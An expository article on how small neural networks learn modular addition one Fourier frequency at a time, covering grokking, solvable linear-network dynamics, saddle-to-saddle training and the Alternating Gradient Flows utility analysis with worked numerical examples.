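# How networks learning group arithmetic acquire Fourier modes one at a time

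## Modular addition, Fourier frequencies and learning in steps

To add two numbers modulo p, add them as usual, divide by p and keep the remainder. With p = 20, the sum of 13 and 9 is 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 with this operation form the cyclic group with p elements, the simplest kind of finite group. A small neural network can learn modular addition from examples, and under some conditions it learns in steps. The error stays almost constant for a long stretch, falls quickly, levels off, and falls again. At each fall, the network learns one more of the several cosine waves, or Fourier modes, that make up the correct answer.

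Researchers use modular addition as a test case because they can write down the finished solution and much of the training that leads to it. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in which a network learns the task and predict their order, timing and size.

### Numbers as shifted vectors

A network takes vectors as input, so each number needs a vector to represent it. Kunin and colleagues fix a single vector x with p entries, the encoding vector, and represent the number a by a·x, which is x with its entries shifted cyclically by a places. The entry of a·x at position c is x[c − a], with the subtraction modulo p. If p = 4 and x = (2, 1, −1, −2), then 0 becomes x itself, 1 becomes (−2, 2, 1, −1), and 3 becomes (1, −1, −2, 2). The network receives a·x and b·x and has to produce (a + b)·x. If both inputs are the vector for 3, it should output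 the vector for 2, (−1, −2, 2, 1).

If x has a 1 at position 0 and zeros everywhere else, then a·x has its single 1 at position a. Most earlier work on the task used this one-hot encoding. The more general encoding allows other choices of x, including ones with some Fourier components stronger than others, whereas a one-hot vector's components all have equal magnitude.

Kunin and colleagues also center the data by subtracting the average of x's entries from each entry, so that the entries sum to zero. The network has no bias term (a constant added to the output), and centering removes the constant part that such a term would otherwise supply.

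### Frequencies, sizes and phases

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector of length p as a sum of waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle of positions. For each k from 0 to p − 1 it gives a complex number, the Fourier coefficient

x̂[k] = Σ x[c] · e^(−2πikc/p), with the sum running over c = 0, …, p − 1.

The size |x̂[k]| measures how much of the wave with k periods the vector contains. The phase s, the angle of the complex number, tells how far that wave is displaced. For a vector of real numbers the coefficients at k and p − k are complex conjugates: they have the same size and opposite phases, and together they describe one real cosine,

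(2|x̂[k]|/p) · cos(2πkc/p + s).

A "frequency" below therefore means k together with its conjugate p − k. For even p, the frequency p/2 is its own conjugate, and the factor of 2 drops out. The coefficient at k = 0 is the sum of the entries, which centering sets to zero. For a one-hot vector every coefficient has size 1, so all frequencies are equally strong.

Shifting x by a places multiplies x̂[k] by e^(−2πika/p), which changes its phase but not its size. Adding two numbers modulo p thus amounts to adding two angles, because angles repeat after a full turn. With p = 20, a shift by one place turns the wave of frequency 1 by 18 degrees, so 13 and 9 correspond to 234 and 162 degrees. Their sum is 396 degrees, which is the same direction as 36 degrees and corresponds to 2.

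### How researchers found the waves in trained networks

Networks can learn this trick without having it built in. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the first hint of this in *Grokking*, where they trained small transformers (the architecture behind large language models) to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. The network received each number as a symbol with no internal structure. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions, the points for the numbers formed a circular arrangement, and repeatedly adding 8 led around it. They did not carry out a Fourier analysis.

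In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo p = 113 and found that it relied on five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency k, the network turns the inputs a and b into sines and cosines, combines them with the trigonometric addition formulas, and gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer. One frequency alone only weakly separates the right answer from some wrong ones, but the five waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. This is fairly strong evidence that the network uses these waves to compute its answers and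 that they are not merely a pattern in the weights.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) reduced the network to two layers with a squaring nonlinearity and wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden neuron has three cosines of the same frequency, one for each input and one for the output. The phases of the two input cosines must add up to the phase of the output cosine. Gromov found periodic weights whose phases approximately satisfied this condition in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

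All three works also dealt with grokking, Power and colleagues' term for generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. To produce it, they held back part of the table. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, they trained on half of the table. Accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30 percent of the pairs, divided the process into memorization, the gradual formation of the Fourier mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero) removes the memorized part. Their networks grokked only with this kind of regularization, though Gromov's two-layer networks grokked without it.

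Grokking and stepwise learning are easy to confuse because both involve a long wait followed by a sudden change. In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it does well on examples it has not seen. Kunin and colleagues train on all p² pairs, so there are no unseen examples, and a network that fits its training data has solved the task. The steps in their loss curves therefore need a different explanation, which cannot involve memorization or weight decay. It has to account for the order in which the frequencies appear and the length of the waits between them.

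### The network, and why it cannot be linear

The network is close to Gromov's. Neuron i has three weight vectors of length p, called uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ, and computes

(⟨uᵢ, a·x⟩ + ⟨vᵢ, b·x⟩)² wᵢ,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The two inner products are plain numbers. The neuron adds them, squares the result, and outputs the vector wᵢ multiplied by that square. The network's output f(a, b) is the sum over all H neurons, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over the whole table:

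L = (1/2p²) Σ ‖(a + b)·x − f(a, b)‖², with the sum running over all pairs (a, b).

The task requires some nonlinearity. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves for every finite group that no linear map can solve the corresponding task when x is centered and nonzero. For modular addition, a short version of the argument is enough. Suppose there were matrices M and N with (a + b)·x = M(a·x) + N(b·x) for all a and b. If we fix a and sum both sides over all p values of b, each position on the left becomes the sum of the entries of x, which is zero. On the right, the N terms sum to zero for the same reason, leaving p·M(a·x). So M(a·x) is zero for every a. By symmetry, N(b·x) is zero for every b. The output would then always be zero, which contradicts x ≠ 0.

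The same averaging also shows that the target has zero average inner product with any function of a alone or of b alone. A linear network therefore cannot lower the loss below its value when the output is zero. A network can do so only if its output includes a term that depends on a and b jointly. Squaring is about the simplest way to get one, because (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B², and 2AB multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. The other two terms don't help with the task, and the network has to remove them.

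### Small weights, saddles and plateaus

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss L fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the list θ of all weights follows dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can sometimes solve this equation or approximate its solution. The weights start as random numbers of typical size α, which is much smaller than 1 in the stepwise regime.

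With such a start the network begins close to the point where all weights are zero. That point is a critical point, meaning that the gradient vanishes there. To see why, multiply every weight by a number t. Each neuron's output contains two factors from its input weights and one from its output weights, so the whole output grows as t³. A shift only rearranges entries, so every target has the same length as x, and the loss along this line is

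L(t) = ½‖x‖² − C t³ + ½ D t⁶.

Here C is the average inner product between output and target at t = 1, and D is the average squared length of the output. At t = 0 both the slope and the curvature are zero, but the loss is not at a minimum. Reversing the sign of every output vector wᵢ reverses the sign of C, so unless C is zero, one of the two signs lowers the loss, which makes this critical point a saddle.

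This flatness explains why training begins slowly. When the weights have size α, the gradient is of order α², so weights around 0.01 change at a rate of order 0.0001 per unit of time. The loss hardly changes at first, so its graph shows a plateau. Once some weights are large enough to affect the output noticeably, the gradient grows with them and the loss drops.

There are more saddles after the first. Kunin and colleagues divide the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones, whose weights are large enough to shape the output. Suppose the dormant neurons are at zero and the active ones have reached a local minimum of the loss over their own weights. The gradient is then zero for the active neurons. It is also zero for the dormant ones, as it was at the start, because each of their outputs is cubic in weights that are zero. Each way of dividing the neurons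 can give such critical points, and 18 neurons can be divided in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways. Training from very small weights appears to visit only a few of these points, staying near one until another group of neurons has grown. For two-layer networks in general, it is still a conjecture that gradient flow jumps from saddle to saddle in this way as α goes to zero, though theorists have proved it in some simpler models.

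### A running example with three frequencies

Kunin and colleagues illustrate the process with p = 20 and an encoding vector made of three cosines. The coefficients are x̂[1] = 10, x̂[3] = 5 and x̂[5] = 2.5, all with phase zero, which gives

x[c] = cos(2πc/20) + 0.5 cos(6πc/20) + 0.25 cos(10πc/20).

The network has 18 neurons, each with 60 weights, and the table has 400 pairs. At the start the output is nearly zero, so the loss is half the squared length of x, or 6.5625. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal (their inner product is zero), so this loss is a sum of separate contributions, and each frequency k that the network has not yet learned adds |x̂[k]|²/p to it.

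| Frequency | Conjugate | Coefficient | Cosine amplitude | Contribution to the starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 17 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

In the simulation, the network learned frequency 1, then 3, then 5, in order of decreasing coefficient. The corresponding loss levels are 6.5625, 1.5625, 0.3125 and zero. After the first drop, the ideal output is a single cosine shifted by a + b places. After the second and third drops, it also includes the higher-frequency components of x.

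The loss measures how closely the output matches the whole vector, which is a stricter test than whether it identifies the right number. After the first drop, the output for every pair is already closer to the correct answer's vector than to any of the other 19, because a wave of frequency 1 has a different phase for each of the 20 shifts. But almost a quarter of the starting loss remains, and the network still has to get through two plateaus.

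## The solvable model: separate modes in linear networks

A linear network cannot learn modular addition, but its equations are simple enough to solve by hand. On tasks it can learn, its loss also shows plateaus and drops when its weights start small. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found conditions under which such a network splits into parts that train independently. One formula gives the length of each part's plateau and the speed of its rise. Theorists treat the Fourier frequencies of modular addition in much the same way.

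### From two weight matrices to separate modes

A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but having two changes how the network trains. The gradient for W₁ contains W₂ as a factor, and the gradient for W₂ contains W₁, so both matrices change slowly when both are tiny.

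Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. Let y be the target for x, and let M be the average of the matrix yxᵀ over the training examples, the input-output correlation. Up to a constant, the loss is then

L = ½‖M − W₂W₁‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and gradient flow follows

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁), dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

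These equations couple all the weights to one another. To decouple them, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes M as a sum of modes sⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ. Each mode maps an input direction qⱼ to an output direction pⱼ, scaled by the singular value sⱼ. (In this section s is a singular value, not a phase.) The input directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are the output directions. For example, if M is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the correct network multiplies one input by 4 and copies the other, and these two operations are the modes of M.

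Now let bⱼ = W₁qⱼ, the hidden-layer vector that the input qⱼ produces, and let aⱼ = W₂ᵀpⱼ, the hidden-layer vector to which the output direction pⱼ responds. In these terms the loss is

L = ½ Σⱼ (sⱼ − ⟨aⱼ, bⱼ⟩)² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩².

The terms before the plus sign are zero when every mode has the right strength. The terms after it measure crosstalk, which is the response in one mode's output direction to an input along another mode's input direction.

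Saxe and colleagues assume a start without crosstalk. For each mode, aⱼ and bⱼ point in the same hidden direction, and different modes have orthogonal hidden directions. The crosstalk terms then contribute nothing to the gradient, so these directions stay fixed and only the lengths a and b of the two vectors change. For a single mode,

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so their difference is constant, and lengths that start equal stay equal. The strength of the mode in the network is the product u = ab (a single number here, not a weight vector). With a = b, the product rule gives du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), or

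du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Each mode has its own equation of this form, and no mode affects another.

### The S-shaped curve and the waiting time

While u is much smaller than s, the equation is close to du/dt = 2su, so u grows exponentially at the rate 2s. The growth is fastest in absolute terms at u = s/2 and dies out as u approaches s. The same logistic equation describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat. Separating the variables and integrating from the starting value u₀ gives

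t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))],

and solving for u gives

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

The curve is S-shaped. It reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), which for small u₀ is very nearly

ln(s/u₀)/(2s).

This is the waiting time. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the final height takes ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, whatever the starting value.

If the two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start at u₀ = 0.001, their waiting times are ln(4000)/8 ≈ 1.04 and ln(1000)/2 ≈ 3.45.

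| Time | Strength of the mode with s = 4 | Strength of the mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.957 | 0.00 |

The loss drops by about 8 around time 1 and by the remaining 0.5 around time 3.5. The curve is not very flat between the drops because u₀ = 0.001 is not very small. With u₀ = 0.000001, the waiting times become 1.90 and 6.91, while the modes still take 0.55 and 2.2 to rise. As u₀ shrinks further, the waiting times and the gap between them grow without limit while the rise times stay the same, so the loss curve looks more and more like a staircase. But two modes of equal strength rise together at any u₀.

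The delay before each mode grows comes from multiplying two weights. In a network with only one matrix, each mode would follow du/dt = s − u, where the right side is not multiplied by u. Every mode would start growing immediately and be halfway to its target at time ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength, so there would be no plateaus and the modes would not be learned one after another.

### Products of three or more factors

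A deeper linear network has more matrices in a row, and with an aligned start each mode's strength is a product of N numbers. If they start equal they stay equal, so u = a^N. The gradient for any one factor contains the product of the other N − 1:

da/dt = a^(N−1) (s − u).

Since du/dt = N a^(N−1) · da/dt, it follows that du/dt = N a^(2N−2) (s − u), and replacing a by u^(1/N) gives

du/dt = N u^(2−2/N) (s − u).

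For N = 1 and N = 2, this reduces to the two equations above. For N = 3, it becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). This is the relevant case for the modular-addition network, where a neuron also multiplies three weight factors.

The extra factor changes how the wait depends on the start. While u is small, the equation for a single factor with N = 3 is da/dt ≈ s a², whose solution satisfies

1/a(t) = 1/a₀ − st.

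The factor stays near its starting size a₀ for most of the wait and then rises sharply at about t = 1/(s a₀). If a₀ = 0.1, so that u₀ is again 0.001, this estimate gives waits of 2.5 for s = 4 and 10 for s = 1. The exact times to half height are about 2.4 and 9.1. Shrinking the starting weights tenfold makes these waits roughly ten times longer, whereas with two factors it adds only ln(10)/s to the wait.

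The three-factor network also separates the modes more cleanly. When the strong mode reaches half height, the weak one has grown from 0.001 to about 0.002, compared with about 0.008 in the two-factor network. The steps are therefore visible even when the starting weights are not extremely small.

### Random starts and greedy low-rank learning

Real training starts from random weights, which have considerable crosstalk. Saxe and colleagues' curves still closely matched simulations of linear networks trained from small random weights. This is because small weights largely align with the modes before they grow large enough to noticeably affect the output.

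Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, explain this with a slightly simpler model. They write a symmetric matrix W as AAᵀ, where A is a square matrix of trainable weights, and minimize a convex function f(W), such as the squared error on some observed entries of an unknown matrix. Near the origin, gradient flow is approximately

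dA/dt = QA, with Q = −∇f(0).

The part of A along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue μ therefore grows as e^(μt). If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 1, by the time the leading part has grown a thousandfold, the next has grown by a factor of only 1000^(1/4), or about 5.6. A random matrix thus becomes almost entirely a single mode, as in power iteration, the standard numerical method for finding a leading eigenvector. When f is the squared distance to a fully known matrix and A starts as a small multiple of the identity, each eigenvalue σ of W follows dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ), which is again Saxe's mode equation.

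For other functions f the modes no longer separate, and Li and colleagues describe the training by an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. It starts from the zero matrix. Each round raises the matrix's maximum rank by one (allowing one more mode in its decomposition), moves the matrix slightly along the top eigenvector of −∇f at the current solution, and runs gradient descent until the weights stop changing. The algorithm ends when −∇f has no positive eigenvalue, because then no further mode would lower f. Under some assumptions, including that the top eigenvalue is unique each time gradient descent stops, gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights follows the algorithm's path.

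The result settled a dispute about which solution such training finds when many fit the data. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that it finds the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues used their greedy algorithm to build a counterexample. They also proved that, for products of three or more matrices with a start proportional to the identity, training follows a deep version of the algorithm at least in its early stage. In these deeper products, the low-rank path depends much less on extremely small weights, which fits the sharper separation in the three-factor equation.

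Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) describe this process in terms of saddles in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. They study deep linear networks as the width w grows, with starting weights of variance w^(−γ). The starting point is very close to a global minimum of the loss and far from any saddle when γ is below 1, but close to a saddle and far from any global minimum when γ is above 1. They conjecture that in the limit of very large γ, gradient descent passes near a sequence of saddles whose linear maps have increasing rank. Their theorem covers the path between the first two saddles, and numerical experiments support the rest.

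The proof is harder beyond that point because the weights that are still small when the network reaches the next saddle have already been growing during the earlier plateau. Each grows at its own rate, so the proof has to track how large each has become.

### Diagonal networks: a proof for the whole sequence

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, did this for a more restricted network. It performs ordinary linear regression, predicting a number as ⟨β, x⟩, but each coefficient is a product of two trainable weights, βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. The network has no connections between coordinates, so when the inputs are uncorrelated, each coordinate is one of Saxe's modes. Pesme and Flammarion also allow correlated inputs. They require only that the data avoid certain exact coincidences, which data from a continuous distribution do with probability one.

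They start each aⱼ at √2·α and each bⱼ at zero, and measure time in units of ln(1/α), since otherwise the first plateau would become infinitely long as α goes to zero. The central quantity is a running total for each coordinate,

Sⱼ(t) = −∫ ∂L/∂βⱼ dt,

which adds up the downhill slope of the loss along βⱼ since the start of training. A short calculation shows why it matters. Gradient flow makes aⱼ + bⱼ grow at a rate proportional to the downhill slope and makes aⱼ − bⱼ shrink at the same rate. In the new time unit this gives

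aⱼ + bⱼ = √2·α^(1−Sⱼ), aⱼ − bⱼ = √2·α^(1+Sⱼ).

While Sⱼ lies strictly between −1 and 1, both exponents are positive, so the weights vanish as α goes to zero and the coordinate is dormant. When Sⱼ reaches 1, the sum stops vanishing and βⱼ can become positive. Similarly, βⱼ can become negative when Sⱼ reaches −1.

These totals determine the whole course of training. On a plateau β is constant, so each total changes with a constant slope. The plateau ends when the first total reaches 1 or −1. The network then jumps to the point that minimizes the loss over the coordinates whose totals are at 1 or −1, with each coefficient either zero or of the sign determined by its total. The slopes take new values there, and the totals continue from where they were. Pesme and Flammarion prove that gradient flow converges to this sequence of jumps as α goes to zero, at all times except those of the jumps. The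 loss falls at every jump, and the final point has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among the solutions that fit the data best.

When the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients βⱼ* are well separated in size, the coordinates switch on one at a time, in order of decreasing |βⱼ*|, at times of about 1/|βⱼ*|. Saxe's waiting time, ln(s/u₀)/(2s), gives the same answer. With u₀ = α², its leading part is ln(1/α)/s, which is 1/s in the rescaled time.

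Training can be less orderly when inputs are correlated, because an active coefficient can return to zero. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two coefficients whose correct values are −0.2 and 2. Training goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The small coefficient first becomes active with the wrong sign because its input is correlated with the other input and can partly substitute for it. To change sign, its running total has to move from 1 to −1, and the coefficient is zero during that time.

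The direction in which training leaves a saddle depends on the running totals as well as the slopes, so it is not always the direction in which the loss curves downward most steeply, as is commonly assumed. Suppose that at some saddle one dormant coordinate has a total of 0.9 from earlier plateaus and a slope of 0.1, while another has a total of 0.2 and a slope of 0.4. The first reaches 1 after one unit of time and the second after two, so training leaves along the first even though its slope is smaller.

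The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show how small α must be for a real run to resemble the limit. In Pesme and Flammarion's experiments, the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle.

### Alternating Gradient Flows in linear networks

Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), the approximation that Kunin and colleagues use for modular addition, follows a similar pattern. On a plateau, each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, a measure of how well its output matches the residual (the target minus the network's current output). The utility also determines how fast the neuron's weights grow. When the weights reach a length of 1, the neuron becomes active. The active neurons then move to a minimum of the loss before the next plateau begins.

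Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, the saddles and jump times of this procedure converge to those of Pesme and Flammarion as α goes to zero, and therefore to those of gradient flow. A neuron in a diagonal network is a pair (aⱼ, bⱼ), so it turns in a plane, and this rotation has an exact solution. The neuron's utility summed over time has the form ln cosh(z), where z grows without limit as α shrinks. Since ln cosh(z) is close to |z| for large z, the accumulated utility converges to the absolute value of Pesme and Flammarion's running total. Both procedures activate a neuron when that value reaches 1.

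Fully connected linear networks are harder to analyze because a hidden neuron is no longer a natural unit. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse mixes the neurons but leaves the output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues instead apply AGF to orthogonal directions in the hidden layer, one of which becomes active in each round. In the limit of vanishing initialization, this version of AGF coincides with greedy low-rank learning.

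On this basis they conjecture the full course of training for a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs, whitened or not. After k drops in the loss, the network should compute the best rank-k approximation to the target. The conjecture also gives a formula for each jump time, which subtracts the progress the mode has already made on earlier plateaus. For whitened inputs, it predicts that the k-th strongest mode jumps at time 1/sₖ and that the remaining loss is half the sum of the squared singular values not yet learned. In the example with s = 4 and s = 1, the loss levels are 8.5, 0.5 and zero.

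Kunin and colleagues tested the formula on networks whose inputs had very unequal variances, once with input directions that matched the modes of the task and once with directions that did not. The predictions were close to the simulated singular values in both tests. Nobody has yet proved the conjecture, and agreement at a finite α in a few runs cannot show that the limit holds in general.

Similar steps occur beyond linear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, present a framework that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They call a solution simple if a network can express it with few hidden units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. In this framework, training moves from saddle to saddle toward solutions that need more units, which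 in linear networks are solutions of higher rank. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of such training for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. It describes the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

The diagonal-network proof is hard to extend to modular addition mainly because of the third weight factor. In a network with two factors, a dormant neuron turns at a speed that does not depend on the size of its weights, while the plateau's length is proportional to ln(1/α). As α goes to zero, turning takes up a vanishing share of the plateau, so a theorist can treat the neuron as aligned from the start. With three factors, smaller weights turn more slowly, and the turning time and the plateau both grow in proportion to 1/α. The neuron therefore spends a fixed share of the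 plateau turning, however small its weights are.

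## On the plateau: small neurons turn toward one frequency

At the start of training, each neuron's weights are random, so its three vectors u, v and w contain a little of every frequency. By the end of the plateau, each neuron that is about to grow consists almost entirely of one frequency. AGF describes this change through each dormant neuron's utility, which for modular addition splits into one simple term per frequency.

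### Utility

Suppose that training has reached a saddle, and that the active neurons together produce the output f_A(a, b). The residual is then

r(a, b) = (a + b)·x − f_A(a, b).

On the first plateau there are no active neurons, and the residual is the whole target. Let fᵢ be the output of the i-th dormant neuron, and let avg be the average over all p² pairs. Expanding the square in the loss gives

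L = ½ avg‖r‖² − Σᵢ avg⟨fᵢ, r⟩ + ½ avg‖Σᵢ fᵢ‖².

The first term does not depend on the dormant neurons. The second has a separate part for each of them, which Kunin and colleagues call the neuron's utility:

U(θᵢ) = avg⟨fᵢ, r⟩.

Here θᵢ is the list of the neuron's weights. The third term contains all the interactions among the dormant neurons, but it has degree six in their weights, whereas the utility has degree three. For weights around 0.01, the two are of order 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. Without the third term, gradient flow becomes

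dθᵢ/dt = ∇U(θᵢ),

so each dormant neuron climbs its own utility independently of the others. The dormant neurons also disturb the active ones, but their combined output is so small that the residual barely changes. AGF ignores this disturbance and keeps the residual fixed until the next neuron becomes active.

### Direction and length

Write a neuron's weights as θ = ℓn, where ℓ is their length and n is a unit vector that gives their direction. The utility is cubic, so U(θ) = ℓ³U(n), and its gradient grows as ℓ². The part of the gradient along n changes the length, and the part at right angles to n changes the direction:

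dℓ/dt = 3ℓ² U(n), dn/dt = ℓ ∇⊥U(n),

where ∇⊥U(n) is the gradient at n without its component along n. The factor 3 comes from Euler's identity for cubic functions, ⟨n, ∇U(n)⟩ = 3U(n). The second equation has one factor of ℓ fewer because a step of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

If ℓ is 0.01, the direction changes at a rate of order 0.01 and the length at a rate of order 0.0001. A neuron can therefore turn through a right angle while its length is still a few hundredths. But the length's relative growth rate is 3ℓU(n), which is of the same order as the rate of turning, so turning takes up a fixed share of the plateau.

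Two neurons that start in the same direction follow the same path over the unit sphere, but the longer one turns faster. AGF can therefore treat the turning as maximizing U(n) over all unit vectors n.

Reversing the sign of w reverses the sign of the utility U(n), so a random neuron is as likely to start with negative utility as positive. About half the neurons therefore shrink at first. Turning never lowers a neuron's utility, and the neuron grows once its utility is positive.

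### The utility as a sum over frequencies

On the first plateau, let A = ⟨u, a·x⟩ and B = ⟨v, b·x⟩. The neuron's output is (A + B)²w, so its utility is

U(θ) = avg[(A² + 2AB + B²) ⟨w, (a + b)·x⟩].

The A² and B² terms each depend on only one of the two inputs, so they average to zero against the centered target, leaving the product term 2AB.

Now write each of the three remaining factors as a sum of waves. A shift multiplies the Fourier coefficients of x by a phase factor, so

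A = (1/p) Σ û[k] conj(x̂[k]) e^(2πika/p),

where conj is the complex conjugate. B has the same form with v and b. The last factor, which is a real number, is

⟨w, (a + b)·x⟩ = (1/p) Σ conj(ŵ[k]) x̂[k] e^(−2πik(a+b)/p).

Multiplying the three sums produces every combination of three frequencies. Averaging over a removes the terms in which the frequency from A differs from the one in the last factor, and averaging over b does the same for B. Only terms with the same frequency in all three places remain:

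U(θ) = (2/p³) Σ |x̂[k]|² û[k] v̂[k] conj(ŵ[k] x̂[k]), with the sum running over k = 1, …, p − 1.

A version with real numbers is easier to work with. Let u_k be the wave of frequency k in u, with length |u_k|, and define v_k and w_k in the same way. Combining each frequency with its conjugate gives, for odd p,

U(θ) = Σ g_k |u_k| |v_k| |w_k| cos φ_k, where g_k = √(2/p³) · |x̂[k]|³,

and k now runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The angle φ_k = s_u + s_v − s_w − s_x combines the phases of frequency k in u, v, w and x. The coefficient of x is cubed because it enters once through each input and once through the target.

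When the active neurons have fully learned a frequency, the residual no longer contains it, so its term disappears from the sum. On later plateaus, the utility has the same form with fewer terms.

### The highest utility

Kunin and colleagues prove that the unit vectors with the highest utility consist of three cosines at the strongest frequency ξ, the one with the largest |x̂[k]|:

u[c] = A_p cos(2πξc/p + s_u),
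v[c] = A_p cos(2πξc/p + s_v),
w[c] = A_p cos(2πξc/p + s_w).

All three have the amplitude A_p = √(2/(3p)), and their phases satisfy s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x up to full turns. The maximum is

√(2/(27p³)) · |x̂[ξ]|³.

To prove this, let q_k be the share of the neuron's squared length that belongs to frequency k, so that |u_k|² + |v_k|² + |w_k|² = q_k. The cosine of φ_k is at most 1, and three lengths whose squares add up to q_k have the largest product when they are all equal to √(q_k/3). Every unit vector n therefore satisfies

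U(n) ≤ Σ M_k q_k^(3/2), where M_k = g_k/(3√3) = √(2/(27p³)) · |x̂[k]|³.

The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1, so q_k^(3/2) is at most q_k and the sum is at most the largest M_k. The utility reaches this bound only if the strongest frequency has a share of 1, the three waves have equal lengths, and their phases satisfy the condition above.

| Frequency in the running example | Coefficient | g_k | Highest utility M_k |
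|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.8 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.98 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.247 | 0.0475 |

Halving a coefficient divides the highest utility by eight. All phases of x are zero in this example, so the phase condition becomes s_u + s_v = s_w, the same rule as in Gromov's hand-built weights. This leaves two of the three phases free, so neurons at the same frequency can end up with different phases.

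For even p, the frequency p/2 needs separate treatment because it is its own conjugate. For the same coefficient, its highest utility is √2 times that of any other frequency. It can therefore come first even if another frequency's coefficient is up to about 12 percent larger. Marchetti and colleagues include this factor in their formula for general groups. The factor makes no difference in the running example, where x̂[10] is zero.

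### Weaker frequencies are local maxima too

Kunin and colleagues also state that the utility has no other local maxima, and conclude that gradient ascent from almost any starting point leads to the strongest frequency. Their proof fixes the phases correctly, but they give no argument for the remaining step, that only the dominant frequency gives a local maximum, which they call "easily seen". The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that this step fails whenever x contains more than one frequency.

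A neuron that consists entirely of frequency 3 and has that frequency's highest utility, 0.380, loses utility if it moves slightly toward frequency 1, even though frequency 1's highest utility is eight times as large. Giving the neuron frequency-1 weights of size ε moves a share ε² of its squared length to frequency 1. The new term adds at most 3.04ε³ to the utility, while the loss of weight at frequency 3 lowers it by about 0.57ε², because (1 − ε²)^(3/2) is roughly 1 − 1.5ε². For ε = 0.1, the gain is at most 0.0030 and the loss is about 0.0057. For ε = 0.01, the loss is almost 19 times the largest possible gain.

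The bound from the previous proof turns this into a general result. If frequency 3 has the share 1 − δ, the utility is at most

M₃(1 − δ) + M₁δ^(3/2) = M₃ − δ(M₃ − M₁√δ).

This is at most M₃ if √δ ≤ M₃/M₁ = 1/8, so a neuron with at least 63/64 of its squared length at frequency 3 has utility at most M₃. The same argument applies to every frequency in x that the network has not yet learned, so each has its own local maxima.

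A neuron that mixes frequencies is not a local maximum, because the function q^(3/2) is convex (it curves upward). Shifting a little weight between two of its frequencies, in one direction or the other, raises the bound, and a neuron with the best phases and lengths attains the bound. The local maxima are therefore exactly the neurons that have a single frequency, have three waves of equal length, and satisfy the phase condition.

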